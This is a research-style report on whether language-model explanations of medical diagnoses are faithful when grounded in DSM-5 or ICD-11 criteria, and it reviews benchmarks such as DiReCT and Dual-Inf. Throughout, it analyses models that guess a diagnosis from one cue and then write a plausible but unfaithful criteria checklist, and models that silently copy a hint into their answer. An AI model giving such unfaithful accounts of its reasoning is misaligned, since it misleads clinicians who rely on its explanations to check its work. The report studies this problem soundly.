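# Explanations of diagnoses by language models: does grounding them in diagnostic criteria make the reasoning faithful?

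## What diagnostic criteria are and what a faithful explanation would be

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and write out reasons for it. Many medical systems built on these models also make them cite published diagnostic criteria and link each one to something in the record, which is called criteria grounding. The output resembles a careful clinician's reasoning, but it may not show how the model arrived at its diagnosis.

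Diagnostic criteria are the published conditions a patient must meet for a diagnosis. Psychiatry relies on them heavily because few of its disorders can be confirmed by a blood test or a scan. Its two main manuals are DSM-5 (the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013 and revised in 2022 as DSM-5-TR) and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, describe clinical diagnosis as matching a patient's symptoms to the rules in these manuals, which run to more than a thousand pages. Other branches of medicine have criteria too. For example, one criterion for acute liver failure is that the patient has no earlier history of cirrhosis. In a case from *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the patient's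 note did not satisfy this criterion, and a model trained for diagnosis gave that as its reason for leaving the diagnosis uncertain.

### The criteria for a major depressive episode

The major depressive episode makes a useful example because its rule is short and yet contains a count, a duration and several exclusions. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the whole text, which the 2022 revision left as it was. Criterion A is a list of nine symptoms:

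1. depressed mood most of the day, nearly every day, whether the patient reports it or others observe it (looking tearful is one of the manual's own examples)
2. a marked loss of interest or pleasure in almost everything
3. a significant change in weight without dieting, or a change in appetite
4. insomnia, or sleeping too much
5. agitation or slowing that other people can see
6. fatigue or loss of energy
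7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or making decisions
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide, a suicide plan or a suicide attempt

The patient must have at least five of the nine symptoms within the same two weeks, and these must be a change from how the patient was before. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Most of the symptoms must occur nearly every day. Symptoms that clearly come from another medical condition do not count. Criterion B adds that the symptoms must cause clinically significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of life. Criterion C rules out episodes brought on by a drug or a medical condition. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016) gives an underactive thyroid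 as an example.

Those three criteria define the episode. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder also requires that a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia does not better explain the episode, and that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode (a spell of abnormally raised mood and energy), apart from any caused by a substance or an illness.

"Five of nine" is a threshold rule, meaning that it requires a minimum number of items from a list. The ICD-11 rule for schizophrenia is another, requiring at least two symptoms from a list of seven, including one of the first four, for a month or more. Patients who meet the same threshold can have very different symptoms. There are 256 ways to have five or more symptoms out of nine, and 29 of them include neither depressed mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227 that qualify. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic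 and atypical specifiers* gives this figure and reports that one survey of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients found 170 of the 227. Two patients with five symptoms each must share at least one, since the list has only nine, but as *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* points out, they may share only one. Even that one could be insomnia in one patient and oversleeping in the other. Counting such variants separately brings the number of qualifying profiles to 16,400.

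So a diagnosis need not depend on any single symptom. A patient with seven symptoms, including both core ones, would still meet the criteria if any one of them were absent. This complicates experiments that remove one fact at a time to see whether a model's answer changes.

### One explanation, two ways of arriving at it

Here is an invented note.

> A 34-year-old woman, a school librarian, was well until three weeks ago. Since then, her mood has been low most of the day, nearly every day. On nearly all of those days she has also woken at four and not got back to sleep, felt exhausted and worthless, and been unable to keep her mind on a page of print. She still enjoys her choir, and her appetite and weight are steady. She shows no visible restlessness or slowing and has no thoughts of death. She has missed six days of work and was tearful in the interview. She does not use alcohol or drugs,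 her thyroid tests are normal, and she has no history of mania or psychosis.

And here is an invented explanation from a model.

> The patient meets the criteria for depressed mood (low for three weeks, tearful), insomnia (wakes at four), fatigue (exhausted), worthlessness, and poor concentration (cannot follow a page). The patient does not meet the criteria for loss of interest, weight or appetite change, visible agitation or slowing, or thoughts of death. Five of the nine symptoms, including depressed mood, have therefore been present for more than two weeks. They impair the patient, who has missed six days of work. No drug, medical condition, psychosis or mania accounts for them. The diagnosis is a major depressive episode.

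A psychiatrist would find little to correct here. But at least two quite different processes could have written it.

Suppose one model does what the text describes. It looks for each listed symptom in the note, counts five, checks the duration and the exclusions, and reaches the diagnosis because the conditions hold. Now suppose a second model reaches the same diagnosis from the word "tearful" alone, because that word appeared beside diagnoses of depression many thousands of times in its training text. It then fills in the checklist from the note, and since the note contains five symptoms, its checklist matches the first model's word for word.

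Both models diagnose the librarian correctly, so the difference between them doesn't affect her, but it matters for the next patient. If the same symptoms had lasted five days instead of three weeks, the counting model would withhold the diagnosis, while the guessing model would still give it because the patient is tearful. If only the word "tearful" were removed, the counting model would still give the diagnosis, since the patient reports low mood herself, but the guessing model would lose the cue it relied on. Tearfulness is also not much of a guide to which disorder a patient has. According to the American Psychiatric Association's chapter on *Depressive Disorders*, sad, empty or irritable mood is common to the whole group, and the disorders differ in duration, timing or presumed cause. A doctor who took the explanation as evidence that the model attends to duration would be wrong about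 the guessing model in exactly the cases where the diagnosis depends on duration.

A real model could count and guess at the same time, and the guess could influence its diagnosis more for some patients than for others.

### Patient match, rule application, faithfulness

The librarian's case raises three separate questions. Patient match is whether the record contains the finding that the explanation cites for each criterion. Rule application is whether the counts, durations and exclusions combine as the criteria require. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reports what produced the model's answer. Small changes to the example can make the explanation fail any one of these tests and still pass the other two.

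If the note didn't mention exhaustion, a model might still infer from the patient's poor sleep that she is tired, count fatigue as a fifth criterion and diagnose an episode. Its explanation would list fatigue among the five. The patient match would be wrong, because nothing in the record mentions her energy. But five criteria do satisfy the threshold, and the explanation would be faithful, because the model did rely on the inferred fatigue to reach five.

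If the record includes the exhaustion but not the trouble with concentration, four symptoms remain. Suppose a model identifies all four correctly, treats four as enough for the diagnosis, and says so in its explanation. Every finding it cites is in the record, and the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer, but the model applied the wrong rule.

With the original note, the model guessed the diagnosis from the word "tearful". Its explanation cites five findings that are all in the record, totals them correctly, and gives the correct diagnosis. It is wrong only in implying that the model reached the diagnosis from those findings.

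Anyone with the note and the manual can catch the invented fatigue or the wrong threshold, but they can't catch the guess, because no line of that explanation contains an error. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, draw nearly the same distinctions in a scoring scheme for clinicians who grade model output. One score covers whether the record supports the claims about the patient, so a plausible finding nobody documented counts as unsupported. Another covers whether each step of reasoning is clinically defensible. Jiang and colleagues warn that neither score shows that the written reasoning caused the answer, and they argue that testing this requires studies in which researchers change the evidence or the reasoning and observe what happens to the output. They have not yet tested whether different raters agree when they use the rubric.

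### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing systems in general, gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the plausible but unfaithful kind may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons, and wrongly believes that the model based its prediction on those reasons.

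They also hold that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched its workings would not need the explanation. Ratings measure plausibility instead. Any panel of psychiatrists would give the two models in the librarian's case identical marks, because the models wrote identical text. They see the same defect in comparing explanations with experts' reasons, since this rewards a model for writing what a person thinks it *should* have relied on.

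In a thought experiment from the same paper, a system highlights parts of its input to explain each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, yet the highlighting has no connection with how the system reaches its answers. An explanation can therefore help a doctor spot wrong answers and still be unfaithful.

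Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model's real process and so departs from it on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful explanations are, and for which tasks and inputs. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to medicine and distinguishes faithfulness from accuracy. A model can reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning, or give a wrong answer with a rationale persuasive enough to mislead a patient.

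Most of the explanations this report covers are chains of thought, step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13 by Pythagoras' theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30. Writing out steps often improves answers, so the steps can contribute to the answer. But if the prompt also contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without mentioning the hint.

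Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation, and each has a counterpart in the librarian's case.

- Causal relevance means that every step does some work. The librarian has exactly five symptoms, so if someone changed "insomnia: met" to "not met" and the model still gave the diagnosis, that line was idle.
- Causal dependence means that the conclusion really hangs on the steps and not on something off to the side, such as one suggestive word.
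- Completeness means that the text leaves out no factor that was critical to the answer. It need not describe every computation inside the model.
- Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standard, here the manual's.

The last condition, soundness, fits better under rule application. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still count all four conditions as jointly necessary. The model that took four symptoms to be enough supports the concession, because it accurately described the wrong rule it had used. A hospital would want to know both that the account was accurate and that the rule was wrong, since a wrong threshold and a hidden guess need different remedies.

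Medical papers do not all use "faithful" in this sense. In research on text generation, the word describes output that sticks to its source. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on training models to produce such output, gives the example of a medical transcription that must match the record without distortion. *MAM-AI* (2026), about an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, treats an answer as faithful if the supplied guideline passages support what it says, even if it leaves things out. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, which deals with cancer research, counts even a true statement as unfaithful if it is not in the source. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports rates of 91% to 96% for "faithful reasoning" on six datasets, meaning the share of explanations that agree with the input text. All of these uses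 are patient match or close to it. Kim and Wang use the word for agreement between a computer program and the diagnostic manual it encodes, which belongs with rule application. The guessing model's explanation of the librarian's case would count as faithful in all of these senses.

### Why criteria looked like a remedy

Diagnostic criteria have several advantages as a basis for explanations. They are public, so a doctor can look up the rule a model cites. They break a diagnosis into small statements that the doctor can check against the record one at a time. Clinicians also learn these criteria in training, so an explanation based on them has a familiar form.

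This hope predates the systems that use manuals. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tried to get two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to reason in the ways that medical schools teach. They took 518 diagnosis questions from a US medical licensing exam set and removed the multiple-choice options. They then compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with four "diagnostic reasoning" prompts, each based on a different method: forming a differential diagnosis (a list of candidate diseases to narrow down), associating symptoms with diseases, reasoning from the underlying physiology, and Bayesian updating of probabilities. Every prompt included two worked examples in the matching style, but none contained official diagnostic criteria.

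GPT-3.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt. It did about as well with the symptom-association prompt (48%) and worse with the physiology (40%) and differential-diagnosis (38%) prompts. GPT-4 scored 76% with the ordinary prompt and between 72% and 78% with the others, and none of these differences from the ordinary prompt was statistically significant. On about 300 harder published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 38% with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential-diagnosis prompt, a difference that could also be due to chance.

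Savage and colleagues still saw promise in this, because GPT-4 could write in a clinician's style without a clear loss of accuracy, and a doctor could then inspect the rationale for mistakes. They examined 100 of its rationales and found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers, against 18% of those for right ones. False logic is therefore a useful warning sign, though about a third of the wrong answers came without it. The difference is not evidence of faithfulness, because explanations can look worse when answers are wrong without describing how the model reached any of its answers, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of punctuation marks shows. Savage and colleagues were not really trying to show faithfulness. They defined interpretability as a person being able to explore how inputs relate to outputs, which is a weaker requirement.

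Structured reasoning is supposed to make human doctors more accurate, but it did not make GPT-4 more accurate. Savage and colleagues considered two explanations: the model may already have reached the highest accuracy the case descriptions allowed, or its way of reasoning may differ from a doctor's. They also suggested that GPT-4 might be explaining its diagnosis after the fact, in whatever format the prompt requested. A model can easily copy the format of the worked example in the Bayesian prompt without doing any Bayesian reasoning. The example raises the probability of a fat embolism (fat droplets blocking blood vessels) from 0.05% to 5% on one finding, to 10% on the next and to 60% on a third, with no source for any of the numbers.

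Later systems put the manual itself in the prompt, with the same expectation. In *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025) have a model extract symptoms from a conversation, compare them with DSM-5 and check the exclusions. They present the result as transparent and interpretable. *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025) describes cooperating models that question simulated clients using a DSM-5 questionnaire and give "explainable diagnostic rationales". Such expectations seem to be common in medicine. When Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, 217 based a central claim on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. So did 14 of the 35 medical papers, a small sample but nearly twice the overall rate.

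### The checklist as a template

The opposing worry is that criteria are easy to fill in for the same reasons that they are easy to check. A published list specifies exactly what an acceptable justification must contain, and current models hardly need to look it up. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, finds that models know the DSM-5 criteria well but fail when they apply them to ambiguous cases. The criteria also leave room for judgement about how marked a loss of interest has to be, or how much distress is clinically significant. With that room and 227 symptom combinations to choose from, a model that has already settled on depression will often find one that fits.

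*Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners* (Kwon, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of rationale that GPT-4 wrote for diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease, without a formal checklist. To get good sample rationales, the study gave GPT-4 the patient's data and the correct diagnosis and told it to write the reasoning that leads there. GPT-4 wrote the other rationales before giving its own diagnosis. Two radiologists scored both kinds for medical correctness, helpfulness, resemblance to human reasoning and two other qualities. On cases that the models had diagnosed correctly, the two kinds scored about the same. This does not prove that the ordinary rationales were justifications after the fact, but it means that a good score from a specialist could not have shown whether they were.

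The result was different for hard cases, which every model in the study had got wrong. In these cases, the rationales written to support the correct diagnosis scored lower on all five qualities than those GPT-4 wrote when it reached a wrong diagnosis. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the data given to the model did not contain enough to support the correct diagnosis, so it had to argue against the evidence it was given.

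Criteria should make a guessed diagnosis harder to justify. Suppose a model jumps to depression because a man is tearful two days after a funeral, and his record contains only poor sleep and low mood. To show that he meets the criteria, the model has to invent three more symptoms or misstate the threshold, and it also has to misstate the duration. A reader can catch these errors by checking the record and the manual. But the librarian's note contains all five symptoms, so a model that had guessed the diagnosis could list them without inventing anything.

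## Scoring explanations against clinicians' reasons and ratings

Most studies of diagnostic explanations use clinicians as the standard. Some ask clinicians to write their reasons for each case, then score how closely the model's reasons match. Others ask clinicians to rate the model's text. Because clinicians' time is expensive, a second language model often does the comparing.

### DiReCT

*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) contains physicians' reasons for the diagnoses in 511 hospital notes. The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients, and cover 25 disease categories in five specialties, none of which is psychiatry.

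Specialists first turned the published guidelines for each category into a diagram of the steps to a diagnosis. The heart failure diagram starts at "suspected heart failure", which symptoms such as breathlessness support. A high level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, changes the diagnosis to "strongly suspected". An abnormal ultrasound changes it to "heart failure", and the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out at each beat determines which of three types it is. Each link runs from a finding to a diagnosis, so the diagrams have no obvious way to show a rule that counts findings, such as one requiring five of nine.

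Nine physicians then annotated the notes, and three senior colleagues checked their work. The annotators started from the patient's discharge diagnosis. For each step leading to it, they marked the words in the note that supported the step, wrote a short reason and linked it to the relevant diagnosis. The average note had 8.5 marked observations. In 73 notes the decisive finding was missing (a blank sputum culture result, for example), and the physicians added one.

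So the physicians were also justifying a diagnosis they already knew. They know the guidelines and their justifications are good, but those justifications do not record how the treating doctor reached the diagnosis.

The models received each note without any text that revealed the diagnosis. They had to return a diagnosis with their own observations, reasons and intermediate diagnoses. For example, if the physicians marked eight observations and the model lists eight, five of which match, the two lists contain 11 different observations and the overlap is 5/11 (0.45). If the model's reason and intermediate diagnosis also match the physicians' for three of those five, the explanation score is 3/5 (0.60) on the shared observations and 3/11 (0.27) on all 11.

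This score measures agreement with physicians, though Wang and colleagues call it the faithfulness of explanations. In the librarian's case, the guessing model's checklist would get nearly full marks even though it isn't how the model reached the diagnosis. The true explanation, "I diagnosed depression because the note contains the word 'tearful'", would score close to zero.

GPT-4 turbo did best overall of the seven models in the study, all of them now well behind current ones. Its averages depended on what it received besides the note:

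| Extra information in the prompt | Correct diagnosis | Overlap in observations | Explanation score (all observations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the 65 possible final diagnoses | 0.636 | 0.378 | 0.074 |
| The order in which doctors narrow the diagnosis | 0.610 | 0.391 | 0.210 |
| That order plus the criteria for each step | 0.611 | 0.371 | 0.273 |

The top row used a differently built prompt, so it can be compared with the others only roughly. The other two rows differ only in whether the prompt included the criteria. Adding them raised the explanation score by almost a third but did not change average accuracy. The physicians had annotated from the same diagrams, so the criteria gave the model something close to an answer key for the reasons. Some individual diagnoses may have changed even though the average did not, and one other model, Llama 3 70B, did become more accurate with the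 criteria (0.65 against 0.61). But a higher explanation score is what one would expect if the criteria changed the write-up and not the diagnosis.

Researchers still use this method. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) turned DiReCT into a test scored with a checklist, and *MultiDx* (2026) reports "reasoning recall" on 50 DiReCT notes and 300 published case reports.

### Dual-Inf

*Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter and tidier cases, drawn from medical exam exercises. Its 570 notes average 114 words. Two physicians listed the plausible diagnoses for each note and the findings in favour of each, and a third settled disagreements. A typical note has four or five diagnoses with about three reasons each. The first two physicians' lists overlapped by 0.885 for diagnoses and 0.859 for reasons (shared items divided by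 all items), according to the paper's earlier version, *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024), so cases this tidy have something like a standard answer.

Dual-Inf, the system they tested on these notes, makes several calls to a language model. One call reads the note and proposes diagnoses with reasons. Another is given only the proposed diagnoses and lists their typical symptoms. A third compares the reasons with those symptoms, deletes reasons that seem wrong, and adds ones that the first call missed. Any diagnosis with fewer than three reasons goes back for another try, up to five rounds.

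With GPT-4 as the underlying model and GPT-4o as the judge, Dual-Inf scored 0.446 for its reasons. The best comparison method, which samples five chains of thought and keeps the most consistent content, scored 0.334. Dual-Inf also raised the diagnosis score from 0.472 to 0.533.

A reason that Dual-Inf adds after proposing a diagnosis can't have prompted the proposal, but the number of reasons does determine whether Dual-Inf keeps the diagnosis. In one case, a 25-year-old man had chest pain after a car crash. The comparison method suggested a bruised lung and gave two reasons. Dual-Inf dropped that diagnosis because it lacked a third reason, and instead suggested blood in the chest cavity, which was on the physicians' list. It also added the man's breathing rate to the comparison method's reasons for a collapsed lung. Both methods suggested a broken rib as well, citing bruises and tenderness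 over the ribs. This counted as an error because the physicians had not listed it, though many readers would think it reasonable.

The 2024 version describes the output as "faithful interpretations". In the published version this has become "reliable", which suits the evidence better.

### Scores that compare words

Zhou and colleagues also report scores that need no judge. METEOR counts the words two texts have in common, treating word forms and synonyms as matches. It combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's text. BERTScore uses a small language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text. Dual-Inf scored higher than the comparison method on both METEOR (0.333 against 0.251)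 and BERTScore (0.345 against 0.258).

Suppose a psychiatrist writes this reference explanation for the librarian:

> She has had five of the nine symptoms for three weeks, so she meets the criteria.

And suppose two models write these:

> She has had five of the nine symptoms for three days, so she meets the criteria.

> Low mood, early waking, exhaustion, worthlessness and poor concentration, lasting well over a fortnight, justify this diagnosis.

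The version with "three days" contradicts the note and breaks the two-week rule, yet it shares 15 of its 16 words with the reference, a word overlap of 0.94. The other version is correct and more informative, but it shares no words with the reference, and synonym matching would hardly raise its score. BERTScore would give it a higher score because "fortnight" and "weeks" have related meanings, but the wrong version would also score very high because "days" and "weeks" appear in similar contexts. In a diagnosis by criteria, the most important words are often a number, a unit or a "not", and changing one of them barely changes an average over the whole text.

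### Ratings by clinicians

Physicians rated Dual-Inf's explanations for 100 notes from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness and usefulness, and mostly preferred them to the comparison method's explanations. But only 21 of the 100 scored 4 for completeness. In a separate check of 100 faulty outputs, about 76 of Dual-Inf's explanations lacked at least two pieces of evidence.

Explanations seem to fall short mostly by leaving things out. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that around 90% of the steps that leading models write agree with medical knowledge, while completeness scores are between 70% and 80%. Rating scales define completeness by what a clinician would want to see. Jiang and colleagues give their top score only to text that covers every required component or a defensible equivalent. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives 2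 out of 5 to an explanation that covers only a few criteria or findings. The guessing model's checklist for the librarian would be complete on these scales, but not in Barez and colleagues' sense, because it leaves out how much the answer depended on "tearful".

Ratings reveal errors that accuracy figures hide. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model got 95% of diagnoses right, yet experts found clinically wrong steps in about 68% of its explanations. This suggests, though only weakly, that some explanations were unfaithful, because a correct answer given despite a wrong step may not have depended on that step. Some of the errors, however, may have concerned side issues.

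Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, gave the two chatbots the records of 160 outpatients with low back pain. Three senior orthopaedic surgeons, who did not know which chatbot had written which text, rated each chatbot's reasons for its differential diagnoses on five 5-point scales. The scales covered relevance, understanding and reasoning, groundedness (whether the case supports the text), trust and satisfaction, and harm. Average ratings ranged from 3.88 to 4.88.

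Ma and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0.75 or above counts as good. It ranged from 0.758 to 0.952. The three surgeons agreed most on trust and satisfaction (0.943 for DeepSeek, 0.952 for ChatGPT) and less on groundedness (0.781 and 0.758), although groundedness is the scale that a rater can check line by line against the case. The gap is probably partly statistical, because almost every explanation scored near 5 for groundedness and the coefficient drops when scores vary little between explanations. The surgeons' close agreement on trust also doesn't show that the explanations deserved it.

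The surgeons who set the reference diagnoses agreed less as the task became more open. Before they discussed the cases, their kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.914 on whether the problem was musculoskeletal, 0.784 on the main diagnosis and 0.607 on the list of alternatives. The raters later scored the reasons for the alternatives.

The raters also scored the reasoning only in cases that a chatbot had classed as musculoskeletal. DeepSeek wrongly classed 4 of the 20 patients with spinal metastases as something else, and ChatGPT 3, so nobody rated the reasoning behind these mistakes, which are among the most dangerous in the study.

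### A rubric that asks for citations

In *MentalSeek-Dx*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to make psychiatric diagnoses from hospital records using ICD-11 diagnostic criteria. On their test of 712 records, it named the right disorder in 70% of cases, against 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 18 existing models they tried. Twelve medical experts then rated its reasoning and that of three other models on four 5-point scales, without knowing which model they were rating. Sun and colleagues report that their model did best.

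One of the scales, "evidence strength", gives a 5 only to reasoning that explicitly cites high-quality sources such as current clinical guidelines, and a 3 to vague phrases like "studies show". The librarian's explanation could gain a point or two if the model added "according to DSM-5-TR, criterion A" to text it had already written. This would help a doctor who wanted to look up the rule. But the scale rewards citing criteria whether or not the model used them, so a developer who trains a model to do well on it will get more citations.

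The way Sun and colleagues made their training examples adds to the worry, because the model that wrote the reasoning already had the answer. Their prompt for the last stage of reasoning gives a language model the patient's record, the criteria and the confirmed diagnosis, with instructions to write a doctor's "internal diagnostic monologue" that concludes with that diagnosis. The trained model isn't given the diagnosis for a new patient, and it might use the steps it learned to write to reach one. Neither its training data nor the experts' ratings can show whether it does.

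Sun and colleagues also infer from models' written explanations that mainstream models link symptom keywords directly to diagnoses. Psychiatrists reviewed 360 wrong answers from the 18 existing models and most often found wrong inferences, failures to pick out the correct disorder, and omitted symptoms. Sun and colleagues may well be right, but a model that reasons step by step and does it badly could write the same faulty explanations.

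Sun and colleagues illustrate good reasoning with the case of a 31-year-old woman who has had delusions and heard voices for a little over two weeks. MentalSeek-Dx diagnoses acute and transient psychotic disorder, explaining that schizophrenia requires a month of symptoms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnoses schizophrenia, which Sun and colleagues present as a mistake. But the paper also gives schizophrenia as the reference diagnosis. Either this label is a misprint or the benchmark counts the paper's example of good reasoning as an error. Given the recorded duration, MentalSeek-Dx's explanation seems right and the label wrong. Wrong labels make scores against the reference less reliable.

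### Model judges and reasoning graphs

Language models now do much of the work of comparing explanations with clinicians' reasons. DiReCT used a small one, Llama 3 8B, to decide whether two observations or two reasons matched. Three physicians checked its decisions on 100 notes, and it agreed with them about 89% of the time on observations and 84% on reasons. The confidence interval printed beside each figure doesn't contain it, so both figures are best treated as approximate. Switching to GPT-4 turbo as judge moved the scores by less than five percentage points. Using a model as judge makes the comparison cheaper, but the comparison is still based only on the two texts.

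Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, compared the structure of explanations across cases. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three different prompts. GPT-5.4 then converted each of the 750 explanations into a graph, with findings and diagnoses as points, joined by links such as "supports" or "argues against". Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs by hand and found 98% of the links correct.

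Experienced doctors are thought to have reusable patterns for kinds of illness. If models did too, the graphs of their explanations for two similar cases, such as two kidney diseases, should resemble each other more than graphs for unrelated cases. Average similarity was nearly the same, at 0.475 for similar cases and 0.472 for unrelated ones. For comparison, converting the *same* explanation to a graph twice gave a similarity of 0.825. Pairs of models that were both right about a case had graphs about as alike (0.488) as pairs that were both wrong (0.484).

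Patel collected one explanation per model, case and prompt, so we can't tell from the study whether a model would explain the same patient in the same way twice. The similarity score is also insensitive, because about 89% of it comes from the general shape of the graphs, which hardly varies. On clinical content alone, explanations of similar cases overlapped slightly more than those of dissimilar cases, but both figures were close to zero, and even two graphs made from the same explanation scored only 0.43. Patel did not compare the models' explanations with doctors'. Patel therefore claims only that the method found no stable pattern in what the models wrote, which may not match what happens inside them.

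Even a perfect measure of consistency would be hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. Two patients who both meet the criteria for depression may share only one symptom, so faithful explanations of their diagnoses could have little in common. A model that guesses the diagnosis and then fills in a template would also look very consistent.

### Changing the note instead of grading the text

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes, argues that faithfulness cannot be scored as another rubric item because "checklist architectures verify what is stated, not why it was stated." Better raters or a better reference would make judgments of whether an explanation is correct, complete and supported by the record more reliable, but they would not show how the model reached its answer.

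DiReCT also includes, almost incidentally, a small experiment that changes the model's input. Wang and colleagues tested the 73 incomplete notes twice, once as originally written and once with the finding that the physicians had added. With the criteria in the prompt, GPT-4 turbo reached the recorded diagnosis for 26% of the original notes and 59% of the completed ones. Adding one finding changed many of the answers, which is evidence about what those answers depended on.

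On the original notes, the criteria also had an effect that the overall averages hid. Without the criteria, GPT-4 turbo got 24 of the 73 right, sometimes on poor grounds, such as taking a cough as proof of *bacterial* pneumonia. With them, it got 19 right and stopped short of a final diagnosis in 13 cases instead of 7. The scoring counts stopping short as a failure, although the criteria require it when the decisive finding is missing. So the criteria probably influenced some of the diagnoses as well as the write-up. But Wang and colleagues report only averages. Testing whether the explanations were faithful would require checking, note by note, whether the diagnoses that changed were the ones whose explanations had cited the added finding.

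## Experiments that give models the criteria by prompt, retrieval or training

When Wang and colleagues added diagnostic criteria to GPT-4 turbo's prompt in DiReCT and changed nothing else, its written reasons improved but its average accuracy stayed the same. Systems built to ground diagnoses in criteria usually split the task into steps as well, and often train the model, so a better result may not be due to the criteria. Leaving the criteria out of a prompt also doesn't remove them from the model, since *MentalBench* found that current models know DSM-5 well.

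Six systems that give models diagnostic criteria appeared in 2025 and 2026. None of their developers directly tested whether the explanations describe how the model reached its answers, but some of their control experiments provide indirect evidence.

### Five steps in one prompt

Yuan and colleagues call their method Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning. It is a prompt that takes a model through a conversation between a patient and a clinician in five steps:

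1. Extract the patient's symptoms from the conversation.
2. Match the symptoms to three candidate disorders.
3. Check whether the patient meets the diagnostic criteria.
4. Check the exclusions.
5. Give a final diagnosis with the reasoning behind it.

The matching step uses a knowledge graph, a network of short facts that Yuan and colleagues extracted from DSM-5. A typical fact links "major depressive disorder" to "depressed mood" by the relation "has symptom". Other relations cover criteria and exclusions.

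They compared this prompt with a direct request for a diagnosis and with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, on a set of 1,339 conversations about depression. The gains varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
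| MedLlama | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All three prompts contained the DSM-5 criteria, so these figures measure the effect of the five steps but not the effect of the criteria. GPT-4o-mini produced the reference diagnoses by applying DSM-5 to symptoms that experts had marked in the conversations, so Gemini's 0.88 is its rate of agreement with GPT-4o-mini.

A smaller test used 235 conversations with established diagnoses such as asthma, pneumonia and thyroiditis. The five-step prompt also raised scores there, from 0.57 to 0.69 for Claude and from 0.71 to 0.75 for Gemini. DSM-5 has no criteria for any of these illnesses, which suggests that working in steps helps by itself.

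### A confidence score that compares the explanation with the manual

Yuan and colleagues also propose a score for how far to trust each diagnosis, computed from the text of its explanation. A language model splits the explanation into single claims. The method then labels each claim 2 if the DSM-5 graph supports it, 1 if it goes somewhat beyond the graph, 0 if the graph has nothing on it, and −1 if the graph contradicts it. The rest is arithmetic:

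- A claim's match score is the average of two numbers: how close it is in meaning to the relevant facts in the graph, and how far the two mention the same medical terms.
- A claim's weight is its label times its match score.
- The Knowledge Attribution Score is 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S is the sum of all the weights. It always lies between 0 and 1.

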